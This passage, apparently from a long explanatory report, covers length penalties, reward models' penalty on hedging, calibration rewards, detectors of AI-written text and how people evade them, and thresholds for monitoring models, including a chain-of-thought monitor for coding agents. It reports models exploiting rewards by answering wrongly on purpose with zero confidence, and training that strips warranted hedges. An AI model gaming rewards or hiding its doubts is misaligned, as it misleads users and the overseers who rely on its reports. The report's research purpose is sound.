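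An invented example shows how that can happen. If γ is 0.0001, a correct answer receives a reward of 0.9 with a 1,000-token trace and 0.2 with an 8,000-token trace. On a hard problem, a model might succeed 80% of the time with the long trace and 20% of the time with the short one. The average reward is 0.16 for the long trace and 0.18 for the short one, so training would favor the short trace even though it fails four times as often.

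*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports an experiment in which the reward was one point for a correct answer minus 0.005 points per token, whether or not the answer was correct. After 50 training steps, a small Llama model's answers to grade-school mathematics problems had shrunk from an average of 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. Yet the average reward, ignoring any drift term, had risen from 0.15 to 0.21. Training had worked as designed, but the penalty was so large that even a correct answer earned a negative reward if it was longer than 200 tokens.

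Smaller or more selective penalties can do better. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares several kinds. A single penalty on the whole trace reduced length by more than 56% on average but lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 3.9%. Spreading the penalty evenly over the steps gave traces of 4,676 tokens on average. Varying it from step to step gave the same average accuracy with 3,486 tokens, so it matters where in the trace the penalty falls.

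How well a length penalty works also depends on the task. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) reports that one worked surprisingly well on a yes-or-no question about stories. The penalty was capped at half a point, so if a correct answer earns one point, even the longest correct answer scores higher than any wrong one. The paper predicts that penalties will be harder to balance in long-form writing, where there is no single correct answer.

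Penalizing length can make trace length less reliable as a warning sign. If the penalty makes every trace short, few will stand out. If it cuts off necessary work, the wrong answers may come from traces that are too short instead of too long.

### Length-adjusted leaderboards

Public rankings have the same problem as reward models, because a developer can climb them by making its model's answers longer. AlpacaEval, for example, has a language model choose between a system's answers and a set of reference answers, and reports how often the system wins. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled version, which estimates how often the system would win if its answers were as long as the reference answers.

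In simplified form, the adjustment treats the log-odds of winning as a quality difference plus a length effect, then removes the length effect. Suppose a system wins 60% of the time, which is 0.41 in log-odds, and its extra length accounts for 0.30 of that. Removing the length effect leaves 0.11, or a win rate of about 53%.

Adjusting win rates for length can change which method looks better. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on preferences labeled by an ordinary reward model and by one with a fixed length penalty. The penalty raised the plain win rate from 61.7% to 62.9% but lowered the length-adjusted rate from 58.6% to 57.7%. Their fitted correction raised both, to 67.3% and 62.2%, while reducing the average answer from 254 tokens to 174. The differences between the ordinary model and the fixed penalty are too small to choose a winner, but the fitted correction's gains are harder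 to dismiss because its shorter answers won more often by both measures.

Length-adjusted scores have limits. The adjustment is learned across all the prompts, so it may be wrong for a particular one, as Fein and colleagues point out. It can also remove credit that a system earned with useful detail, since detailed answers are usually longer. It corrects only for length, so a system could still gain from lists or a confident tone, and the adjusted score would not show this. A ranking is easier to interpret if it gives the plain win rate, the adjusted win rate, the average length, and accuracy on questions that have a known answer.

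## What happens to hedging when it is penalized or scored

Preference training changes how often models hedge. People choose hedged answers slightly less often than unhedged ones, and reward models can turn this small preference into a large penalty. Some newer training methods instead reward a model when its stated confidence matches its chance of being right.

### From a slight dislike to a large penalty

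Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, traced the penalty through each stage of training, starting with four preference datasets used to train an open reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with boosters (emphatic language). Raters mildly disliked hedges, but they weren't looking for emphasis, since boosters were also slightly more common in the rejected texts.

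The reward model reacted much more strongly. The researchers gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings with a booster 0.82, and hedged openings −1.86. By the Bradley–Terry formula in the previous section, a gap of 5.89 points means the plain opening should beat the hedged one 99.7% of the time. Unfinished replies are odd input for a reward model, so the gap may be smaller for complete answers.

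The language models changed in the same direction. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the pretrained model and the version trained on sample instructions used more hedges than boosters, while the preference-trained version used more boosters than hedges. Meta's Llama 2 models showed a similar reversal. Boosters became more common than hedges even though plain statements had the highest reward. Most of the prompts asked the models to express their certainty, and a model that has to choose between a booster and a hedge gets 2.68 more points with the booster.

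The same bias appears when confidence is stated as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) made two copies of each answer and added a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. Reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when people had rejected the answer itself. Ordinary preference training generally made language models more accurate, but it made their stated confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The training also raised their calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy among answers with similar confidence.

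### Reward models still penalize hedges

In 2026, Fein and colleagues tested the five reward models from the previous section for the same bias. Zhou and colleagues had also used one of these models, DeBERTa. Fein and colleagues took right and wrong answers from four question sets and wrote each answer in two ways: "The answer is…" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". A reward model that can do the task should rank a right answer above a wrong one in either form. Between two wrong answers, it should rank the hedged one higher.

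The table shows averages over the four sets. The last column shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when the right answer was hedged and the wrong one was not.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats the same answer unhedged | Hedged right answer beats unhedged wrong answer | Accuracy lost to the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 34% | 40% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 |
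| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 |

All five reward models preferred the direct wrong answer to the hedged wrong answer on average. The only exception among the 20 combinations of model and question set was AllenAI-Llama-8B on one set of trivia questions, where the hedged wrong answer won 62.6% of the time. The average loss of accuracy was 22.6 percentage points. Fein and colleagues write this as a percentage, but their figures for the individual models show that they mean percentage points. When the right answer was hedged, three of the five models chose the wrong answer more than half the time.

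DeBERTa's accuracy fell the least, but only because it was already at chance when neither answer had a hedge. The test used a single hedging phrase, which adds seven words to a very short answer. Some of the penalty could be for length, since the four newer models also gave lower scores to wordy answers in mathematics.

Fein and colleagues then removed the hedging direction from the reward models' activations, as they had done for length. Accuracy on hedged right answers came within four points of accuracy on direct ones, and average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1%. On questions they had ranked correctly, the corrected models still scored the direct form of a right answer higher, but on questions they had ranked wrongly, they now scored the hedged form higher in 18 of the 20 combinations. The reward models apparently encoded some information about which questions they would rank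 wrongly, and their general penalty on hedging had masked it.

The correction can also go too far. In another test, the researchers had each reward model choose "low", "medium" or "high" confidence for its preferred answer, and measured how well this choice correlated with whether the answer was right. Completely removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, which had been the best of the five. Removing half the effect avoided that loss.

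### Why the penalty weakens the marker

When training penalizes hedging, a language model can gain reward by correcting a wrong answer or by deleting the hedge in front of it. The model may lack the knowledge to correct the answer, but it can always delete the hedge, which raises the reward whether the answer is right or wrong. The penalty therefore discourages hedges even where readers need them most.

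Suppose a model hedges 50% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, and half its answers are wrong. Training then deletes four out of five hedges at random:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 50% | 10% |
| Right answers with a hedge | 20% | 4% |
| Hedged answers that are wrong | 71% | 71% |
| Unhedged answers that are wrong | 38% | 48% |
| AUROC of hedging | 0.65 | 0.53 |

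A hedge still means what it did before, but hedges are now so rare that nine out of ten errors have none. The absence of a hedge is therefore almost no reassurance that an answer is right. A model that lost more hedges from wrong answers than from right ones would be worse, because its remaining hedges would also be misleading. Sadi and colleagues found low hedging rates in current models, which fits this account but doesn't prove that preference training caused the low rates.

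Readers are unlikely to notice the missing hedges. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people decided whether to rely on an AI agent's answers about obscure capital cities. They relied on about 90% of the plain answers, and adding expressions of certainty did not raise that rate. They chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers. Deleting "I'm not sure" from a wrong answer would therefore make many readers accept it.

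The damage can last after the wording improves. In later versions of the game, players saw whether each answer was right. In the first 20 rounds, one group saw five confident errors, and another saw five right answers with needless hedges. Players who saw needless hedges did worse at first, making the correct choice 66% of the time, compared with 76% for those who saw confident errors. But once the agent's wording became accurate, players who had seen needless hedges chose correctly 98% of the time, compared with 86% for those who had seen confident errors.

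### When a hedge deserves a penalty

Raters have some reason to dislike hedges, because hedging a correct answer can make it less likely to be accepted. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, acceptance of the few correct turns that the system hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%, although the size of the drop is very uncertain because there were so few of these turns.

A model can also exploit hedging if its reward only subtracts points for false claims, because "possibly a dog" is then a safer caption than "a dog". To prevent this, *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, allows a number of hedges that grows with the length of the caption, then multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each extra one. Five extra hedges reduce the reward to 61%. This stops a model from hedging everything, but the penalty is the same whether or not the doubt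 was justified.

### Rewarding confidence for being accurate

A better reward would favor high confidence on right answers and low confidence on wrong ones. Leng and colleagues tried this without an answer key. In one of their methods, the model states a confidence *s* between 0 and 1, and the reward becomes

r + 2(r − average)(s − 0.5)

where *r* is the reward model's score for the answer without the confidence statement, and the average covers recent answers. An answer one point above average gains a point if the model states full confidence and loses a point if it states none. For an answer one point below average, the effect is reversed. This reduced calibration error compared with ordinary preference training. But it ties confidence to the reward model's opinion, so a persuasive wrong answer still earns more when the model sounds sure.

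When a program can check the answer, the reward can use the truth instead. Let *q* be the stated confidence, and let *c* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A simple reward is 1 − (q − c)². If the true chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward is

p[1 − (q − 1)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on *q*. It is zero when *q* equals *p* and negative otherwise, so stating the true chance gives the highest average score. At p = 0.6, stating 0.6 scores 0.76 on average, while stating 1.0 scores 0.60. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The squared error (q − c)² is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950.

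Squaring the error is essential. With the reward 1 − |q − c|, a model with a 60% chance of being right would earn 0.52 on average by stating 0.6 and 0.60 by stating 1.0, so it would learn to claim certainty whenever it was more likely right than wrong.

### A reward for deliberate mistakes

A model that chooses its own answer can earn the maximum Brier reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. When the model states its true probability p of being correct, the expected reward is 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.76 at p = 0.6 but 1 at p = 0.

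Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that models do find this loophole. They trained a small Qwen model on the Brier reward alone, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero on every test, including easy mathematics problems that it solved 95% of the time when trained for correctness. Some models trained on rewards with this kind of loophole replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

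Adding a point for a right answer removes the incentive to give a wrong answer on purpose and state zero confidence in it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used the reward c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The model still does best by stating its true chance of being right, but it now also earns more for answers that are more likely to be right. At p = 0.6, it earns 0.36 on average for an honest attempt and 0 for a deliberate mistake stated with zero confidence.

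The weight on the squared error also matters. If it counts double, an honest attempt has an expected reward of *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is below one half. The model then does better by deliberately failing any question it would probably get wrong. Tan and colleagues found this pattern on one set of questions, where accuracy fell from 21% to 10% on the hard ones and from 63% to 53% on the easy ones. The same reward did almost no harm on a set of mathematics problems, so a theoretical loophole doesn't always affect training.

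*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives one point for a right answer, zero for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for λ = 1 and 99% for λ = 100. The developer therefore has to choose one level of caution in advance. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rescales such rewards and averages them over all thresholds, which gives the reward that Damani and colleagues used. A model trained on this reward outputs a confidence level, and each user can decide how high it must be before relying on the answer.

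Damani and colleagues' model had a calibration error of 0.03 on questions like those in its training, compared with 0.37 for a model trained only to be correct. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% and 63.0%. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.69 for their model and 0.50 for the other, whose confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

These scores compare answers to different questions, so the model might only have learned to recognize hard questions. But when several answers to the same question were put to a vote, weighting each vote by its stated confidence gave better results than a simple majority. So trained confidence seems to contain some information about individual answers, unlike the confidence scores in Althoubi's voting tests.

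### Training a model to mark its doubts

A confidence score at the end of an answer comes too late to help the model during its reasoning. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (April 2026), Guo, Gu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to write a special tag whenever it was unsure of a fact. A right answer earned 5 points without the tag and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer earned −2 without the tag and 0 with it.

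With these values, if the chance of being right is *p*, using the tag earns 3.5p on average, and leaving it out earns 5p − 2(1 − p), or 7p − 2. Using the tag has the higher average score when *p* is below about 0.57.

The following results are averages over six sets of factual questions. The paper describes one of its figures, 58.7%, as the share of wrong answers with a tag. It must be a share of all answers, because it and the share of tagged right answers add up to the overall tagging rate. The table is calculated on that basis:

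| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 18% | 29% |
| Wrong answers with the tag | 46% | 82% |
| Right answers with the tag | 3% | 36% |
| Tagged answers that are wrong | 99% | 85% |
| Untagged answers that are wrong | 72% | 41% |

Training cut the share of wrong answers that were silent failures, with no tag to warn the reader, from 54% to 18%, but it also caused many more false alarms. The implied AUROC of the tag rose only from 0.71 to 0.73, so training mainly made the model use the tag more often. That is worthwhile if a missed error does more harm than an unnecessary check. The comparison also slightly favors the untrained model, because only 59% of its responses ended with a clear answer, and some tagged responses may have counted as wrong just because they were unfinished.

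The tag's usefulness depended heavily on the questions. On MuSiQue, a set of hard questions that require several facts, the trained model tagged 95% of its answers, including most of the right ones, so the tag did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On Natural Questions, which come from real web searches, about a third of the wrong answers had no tag.

Guo and colleagues also used the tag to decide when to run a search. They report that the system sent 576 of 653 wrong answers (88.2%) to search, compared with 15.1% before training. But the search was supposed to depend on the tag, and their counts imply that only about 499 of those 653 answers had one, so a figure of about 76% is easier to defend.

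In a separate experiment, they trained the model to state a confidence score, using the same reward as Damani and colleagues. The share of wrong answers with a confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. Across five sets of questions, the model was right 41.6% of the time when its confidence score triggered retrieval and 40.9% when the tag did, compared with 28.4% for an untrained model that always searched. Some of that gain came from the training also improving the answers.

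### New subjects

Calibration carries over only partly to new subjects. When Damani and colleagues tested their model on six unfamiliar sets of questions, its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21, so its confidence percentages were no longer accurate. The error was still much lower than the 0.46 of the model trained only to be correct, but the researchers describe such errors as often high in absolute terms. The AUROC barely changed, at 0.68, so the percentages still separated the model's stronger answers from its weaker ones about as well as before.

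Ranking doesn't always transfer well. When training used mathematics and testing used other subjects, the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.60 and the calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.25.

The direction of the error can also vary between question sets. The results from Guo and colleagues imply that their trained model was overconfident by about 16 percentage points on one set and underconfident by about 21 on TriviaQA. Pooling the two would make the model look better calibrated than it was on either.

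More recent papers also report partial success. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state their confidence before and after reasoning. Training on mathematics improved calibration on science questions and trivia, though noticeable errors remained.

Another approach trains a separate program to judge the language model's answers, without changing the model itself. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) found that the gains from such programs did not reliably carry over from mathematics to code and factual questions. By contrast, *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) found that its program's advantage over other methods grew when it moved from mathematics to factual questions. The two papers used different methods, so the conflict may come from how each program was trained.

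### Ordinary wording

Most of this work trains models to state their confidence as a number, although users mostly read hedges in words. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) gives the most direct evidence that training can improve verbal hedges. On a set of factual questions, hedges from a model fine-tuned to express uncertainty in ordinary language indicated correctness better than stated percentages did. However, the measure relied on the average confidence that people read into each phrase, and people differ widely in how they read phrases such as "I believe".

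That result doesn't show whether a model trained to give accurate percentages also becomes better at using "probably" when nobody asks for a number. There is some reason to doubt it. When Guo and colleagues compared their model before and after confidence training, the change was concentrated in the digits of the confidence score, and the words of the reasoning changed little on average. The model may have learned to give accurate scores while still hedging as it did before.

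A model may already contain the information it needs to word its confidence more accurately. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found signs of a model's likely accuracy in its internal activations even when its stated confidence didn't reflect them. To put a confidence estimate into words, *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) looks up hedging phrases that match a target confidence and has a language model rewrite the finished answer to include them without changing its meaning. The target still has to be accurate, and a group of language models, not people, judged how confident each phrase sounds.

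## Style markers in detectors of AI-written text

Many detectors of AI-written text use the same kinds of features as the failure markers described so far, such as word classes, vocabulary and stock phrases. Researchers have tested these detectors on millions of texts from many models. Some writers also have reasons to evade the detectors, such as students who could be punished for using a chatbot. The detectors therefore provide a long record of what happens to style markers once people act on them.

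### How a feature-based detector works

Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, compute 38 features of human-written and AI-written documents, including sentence count, the share of distinct words, readability and repeated phrases. They keep the 30 most useful and rescale the raw counts to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, so that a word count in the hundreds doesn't outweigh a ratio between zero and one. A classifier then learns how much weight to give each feature.

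Suppose a simple detector counts only nominalizations and the "-ing" clauses that GPT-4o favors. In its training texts, nominalizations average 20 per 1,000 words with a standard deviation of 5, and the clauses average 2 with a standard deviation of 2. A new text has 30 nominalizations and 3 such clauses per 1,000 words, so it is 2 standard deviations above average for nominalizations and 0.5 above for the clauses. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, its score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.4. If the cutoff is 1, the detector flags the text. But it would also flag a lawyer's memo with 35 nominalizations and 2 such clauses per 1,000 words, which scores 1.8, even if the lawyer wrote it without AI.

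Choosing a cutoff involves trading off missed AI text against false accusations. Pudasaini and colleagues cite the detection company Turnitin, which reports wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of human documents. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human essays and catches 80% of AI-written ones. If 20 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, the detector flags 16 of them and about 10 human ones, so humans wrote about 38% of the flagged essays.

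### From 99% accuracy to near chance

Detectors can be very accurate on one kind of text. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, cites a 2023 study by Desaire and colleagues in which a feature-based classifier distinguished human chemistry papers from GPT-3.5 text with more than 99% accuracy. The study used one genre and one model, so the classifier only had to learn how GPT-3.5's chemistry writing differed from that of chemists.

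The same features can work much worse on more varied text. The 30 features that Pudasaini and colleagues selected gave an F1 score of 0.97 on a benchmark whose human texts are largely fiction, but 0.80 on one drawn from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and scientific papers. Performance also fell substantially when they trained a classifier on text from one domain or model and tested it on text from another. The features that best separated human from AI text on data like the training data were the most sensitive to changes in domain, formatting and length.

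Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, tried to find out which features explain such losses. They collected human-written abstracts, news articles, product reviews and answers to questions, and had seven language models write a counterpart to each text using six kinds of prompt. Their detectors were neural networks that took the text itself as input. Accuracy was nearly perfect on text like the training data, but fell as low as 57% when a detector trained on abstracts was tested on news articles. Guessing would give 50%.

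The researchers measured the gap between human and AI text on 80 linguistic features in both the training and test data, then checked whether changes in each gap correlated with lower detector accuracy. When the language model differed between training and test data, the strongest overall correlation was 0.416, for the share of past-tense verbs, which accounts for about 17% of the variation in accuracy. When the kind of text differed, no feature remained significant after a correction for testing so many.

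This analysis might miss some useful features because it keeps the sign of each change. If accuracy falls both when a gap grows and when it shrinks, the two effects can cancel out. Still, the results don't support the idea that correcting for one or two features would make a detector work on every kind of text.

Detectors can also learn to identify a text's source instead of whether a human or an AI wrote it. In Kirichenko's collection of 1,882 Russian documents, a classifier given only the source of each document typically reached an AUROC of 1.0, because human and AI texts came from different sources. In another test, removing emphasis marks without changing the words switched a confident verdict from "machine" to "human".

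### The features that transferred best

*A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of countable features. They trained classifiers on 284 features, using text from 30 language models in ten domains. Each language model was given the first 30 words of a human text to continue. They then removed one group of features at a time and retrained the classifier.

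Lexical richness was the only group of features that helped consistently on unfamiliar models and domains. Its three features are the share of distinct words in a text, the number of words that appear nowhere else in the collection, and lexical density. El Attar and colleagues removed all three together, so the result doesn't show that lexical density would work alone, although Kirichenko describes it as a finding about lexical density.

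These are the F1 scores with different sets of features:

| Features used | Familiar domains and models | Four new domains, GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| All 284 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| All except lexical richness | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Lexical richness only | 0.78 | 0.89 |

The classifier did better on the new material with the three features alone than with all 284, apparently because it had learned patterns from the other 281 that were specific to its training texts.

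The design of the test may have exaggerated the value of rare words. GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 continued the same human texts, so a name that both models mentioned no longer counted as unique, while a detail found only in the human original did. A teacher with a single essay has no such collection to compare it with, and the count would vary with the collection used.

A detector's cutoff may stop working even when its features still rank texts correctly. For each of 70 further tests, El Attar and colleagues left one domain and one family of models out of the training data. The average AUROC was 0.95, close to the 0.97 on familiar material, but the average F1 score was only 0.60. They explain that scores can shift relative to the cutoff on unfamiliar text. The small share of AI texts in each test would also lower F1.

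### When a feature reverses direction

A detector can do worse than chance if a feature that normally indicates AI text indicates human text instead. Gao, Li and colleagues found this in *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (2025), when models imitated particular authors. They trained three small models on the works of seven authors, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain, and had the models continue passages from their books. They then tested seven detectors that rely on how predictable each word is to a language model.

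The detectors' average AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.87 on general text, depending on the model that wrote it, and between 0.32 and 0.49 on the literary imitations. Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.99 on text by ChatGPT but 0.09 on imitations by Qwen3-4B, where it rated the real author's text as more machine-like than the imitation in 91% of pairs. Reversing its verdicts would make it accurate on these texts, but a user would need to know in advance that a text might be an imitation. A detector based on entropy, another measure of predictability, rose from at most 0.41 on general text to 0.76 on the imitations.

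To explain the reversal, Gao and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ordinary from literary human text. It rated AI text on general topics as more ordinary than human text, but rated the AI imitations as more literary than the imitated authors' own writing, as if the models had overdone the style. The feature that reversed is a pattern in the internal activations of GPT-2, an older language model, so the study doesn't show that a count of hedges or verbs would reverse too.

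Imitation may not be the only cause. The imitating models had not been trained to follow instructions, and Reinhart and colleagues found that such models already write more like people. Famous novels may also look predictable to a detector because its language model saw them in training. But the problem also appeared when GPT-4o imitated ordinary bloggers from a few sample posts. The average AUROC was 0.40, though it was 0.69 to 0.84 for three other models.

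### New models or more careful writers

Detectors lose accuracy mainly because new models write differently, writers avoid words they know look artificial, and some people optimize text to evade a detector. The effect of new models is easiest to see where no human edits the text. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic models largely stopped apologizing in their refusals within about two years, as described earlier.

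In academic writing, the effects of new models are hard to separate from those of writers avoiding known markers. In March and April 2024, researchers publicly identified words such as "delve", "intricate" and "realm" as signs of ChatGPT. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in about 1.3 million abstracts posted on arXiv, a site for research papers. The publicized words began to decline in April 2024, while "significant", a common word that ChatGPT also favors, kept increasing. Geng and Trotta argue that authors had started avoiding the publicized words, because the decline began before the May release of GPT-4o, which another group had given as the cause.

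Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, a study of 14,262 papers from CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. "Delve" and related forms rose from 0.07 per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. Of 17 words associated with AI, 11 had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, but only 6 were still at that level in 2026. Kosch and colleagues think newer models stopped producing some of the words. They argue that authors who were avoiding signs of AI would have dropped them all, but "underscore" kept rising, from 0.12 to 0.83 to 1.23 over the same years.

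The monthly arXiv counts are better evidence about timing than the yearly CHI papers. Authors submitted papers for CHI 2024 in September 2023. If the next deadline was a year later, the following year's papers came after both the publicity and the release of GPT-4o, so we can't use them to separate the two causes. The rise of "underscore" is evidence against the idea that authors avoided every well-known AI word, though they may have avoided only the most notorious ones. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) adds that authors may have switched to different models, or that developers may have adjusted existing ones.

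Publicity can also change the models themselves. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes an experiment in which Juzek and Ward had people compare texts, as in preference training. The raters generally preferred texts with words typical of AI, but not those with "delve" or "nuanced", possibly because they recognized these words as signs of ChatGPT. If raters for commercial models react the same way, preference training would teach new models to avoid the publicized words.

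The Reuters Institute cites research by Yakura and colleagues, who found that words typical of ChatGPT became more common in conversational podcasts after its release. If people pick up these words from AI text, detectors will flag more writing by people who never used a model.

### What a falling marker means for AI use

A word known as a sign of AI writing can become less common even if people don't use AI less. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a detector can even lead some writers to use AI more. Suppose a writer likes a chatbot's arguments but uses it for only part of an essay because its clichés lower the quality. If a detector penalizes clichés, the writer has to edit them out. Once they are gone, it may make sense to let the chatbot write the whole essay.

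In this model, a detector never increases the marker it penalizes, so a falling marker is compatible with either more or less AI use. Jagadeesan and colleagues also examined computer science abstracts on arXiv. Many more style words rose and then fell between 2022 and 2025 than in any of the eight earlier periods they checked. They acknowledge that newer models could also explain this pattern.

Common words may be more useful for estimating AI use because they attract less suspicion. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) uses the word "these" to estimate the minimum share of abstracts affected by AI. AI can raise the share containing "these" only by adding it to abstracts that would otherwise lack it. In December 2025, an estimated 67% of abstracts would have lacked the word without AI, and the share containing it was 17 percentage points higher than expected.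 AI must therefore have affected at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%, of all abstracts. A set of 200 marker words gave a minimum of only 11%.

Words that models underuse may last longer as markers than words they overuse. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) points out that an author can easily delete a suspicious word but will find it harder to add missing ones naturally. Methods that use these markers estimate AI use across thousands of papers and can't show who wrote a particular one.

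Deliberate optimization can lower a detector's score without changing who or what wrote the text. The next section describes the same problem in lie detectors.

### Banning words

The simplest way to reduce marker words is to tell the model not to use them. Geng and Trotta had GPT-4o-mini revise abstracts with and without an instruction to avoid "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" and "showcasing". The model revised the whole text in both cases, but the instruction made these words less common, though it didn't eliminate them.

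In their review of verbal tics, Wu and colleagues warn that banning words can change a text's wording without changing its judgments. If a developer bans "great question", a chatbot may still endorse a user's bad plan in plainer words. After a ban, the frequency of the banned words mainly measures how well the model follows the instruction. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend testing the content's accuracy and coverage whenever someone tries to change a model's style.

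Broader changes of style can affect a model's judgment. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, who trained five models to sound warmer. The warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on consequential tasks, and they agreed with false beliefs more often, although their scores on standard benchmarks held up.

### Where the comparison with failure markers breaks down

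High accuracy at detecting AI text doesn't suggest that style can reveal errors equally well, because authorship detectors distinguish model text from human text, while a failure marker has to separate good and bad outputs from the same model. The study of ChatGPT's hotel reviews, described earlier, had the same limitation.

Failure markers are easier to check than markers of AI authorship. Kirichenko notes that a text's origin is a property of the process that produced it, which a reader cannot observe in the text. A teacher often has no way to find out who wrote an essay, but someone who relies on a model for dates can look up a sample of them. When a new model comes out, that person can measure the marker again and choose a new cutoff. Deception is harder to check because it depends on what the model treats as true.

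The motives differ too. A student may edit an essay to avoid detection, but a model's accidental errors, such as a wrong date, involve no attempt at concealment. For these errors, the pressure on markers comes mainly from training, such as the penalties on length and hedging described earlier. It can also come from people who edit the output before passing it on, such as an employee who deletes "I'm not sure" to make a report sound more professional.

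## Using markers to monitor a model during training and use

A developer monitoring a model with a marker has to choose the marker, set a threshold for each model, decide what a flag triggers, and decide whether flags will affect training. The choice of marker limits the later choices. For example, a marker that only tracks task difficulty can't be used to decide which attempts to stop.

### Thresholds for rare failures

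Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are failures, and a monitor catches 80% of the failures (its true positive rate) and wrongly flags 5% of the successes (its false positive rate). Out of 10,000 outputs, it flags 80 of the 100 failures and 495 of the 9,900 successes. Only 80 of the 575 flagged outputs, or about 14%, are failures.

If *f* is the failure rate, *T* the true positive rate and *F* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

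*fT* / [*fT* + (1 − *f*)*F*]

With *T* at 80%, the formula gives these results:

| Failure rate | Right flags at *F* = 5% | Right flags at *F* = 1% | Right flags at *F* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 90% | 99% |
| 1% | 14% | 45% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 7% | 44% |

A monitor can save work even if only 14% of the outputs it flags are failures. A person checking flagged outputs finds a failure in about one of every seven, compared with one in every hundred when checking outputs at random.

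Most surface markers are much weaker than this monitor. If the scores of failures and successes follow bell curves of the same width, catching 80% of failures at a 5% false positive rate requires an AUROC of 0.96. A marker with an AUROC of 0.70, about what trace length reached for DeepSeek-R1, would catch only 18% of failures at the same false positive rate, and fewer than 4% of its flags would be right. Flagging every hedge would be even less precise, with about 2% of flags right at the hedging rates Sadi and colleagues measured.

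The threshold also has to suit the model, since a cutoff based on one model's refusal lengths can misclassify another model's refusals. One way to set it is to score a large set of known successes from the same model and choose a cutoff that only an acceptable share of them exceed. The set has to be large because even if none of 300 successes exceeds the cutoff, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 1%.

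Serious failures can be much rarer than 1%. In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents its staff use. AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* reports that the monitor had covered tens of millions of runs. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment*, about 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, and none reached the highest level. Many of the moderate alerts came from OpenAI's deliberate tests. At a false positive rate of 5%, even ten million runs would have produced half a million false alerts.

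Missed failures are harder to count than false alarms because nobody reviews most of the outputs that a monitor does not flag. OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported through formal channels, but those reports cover only problems that employees noticed. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how many failures the monitor missed in open-ended real use.

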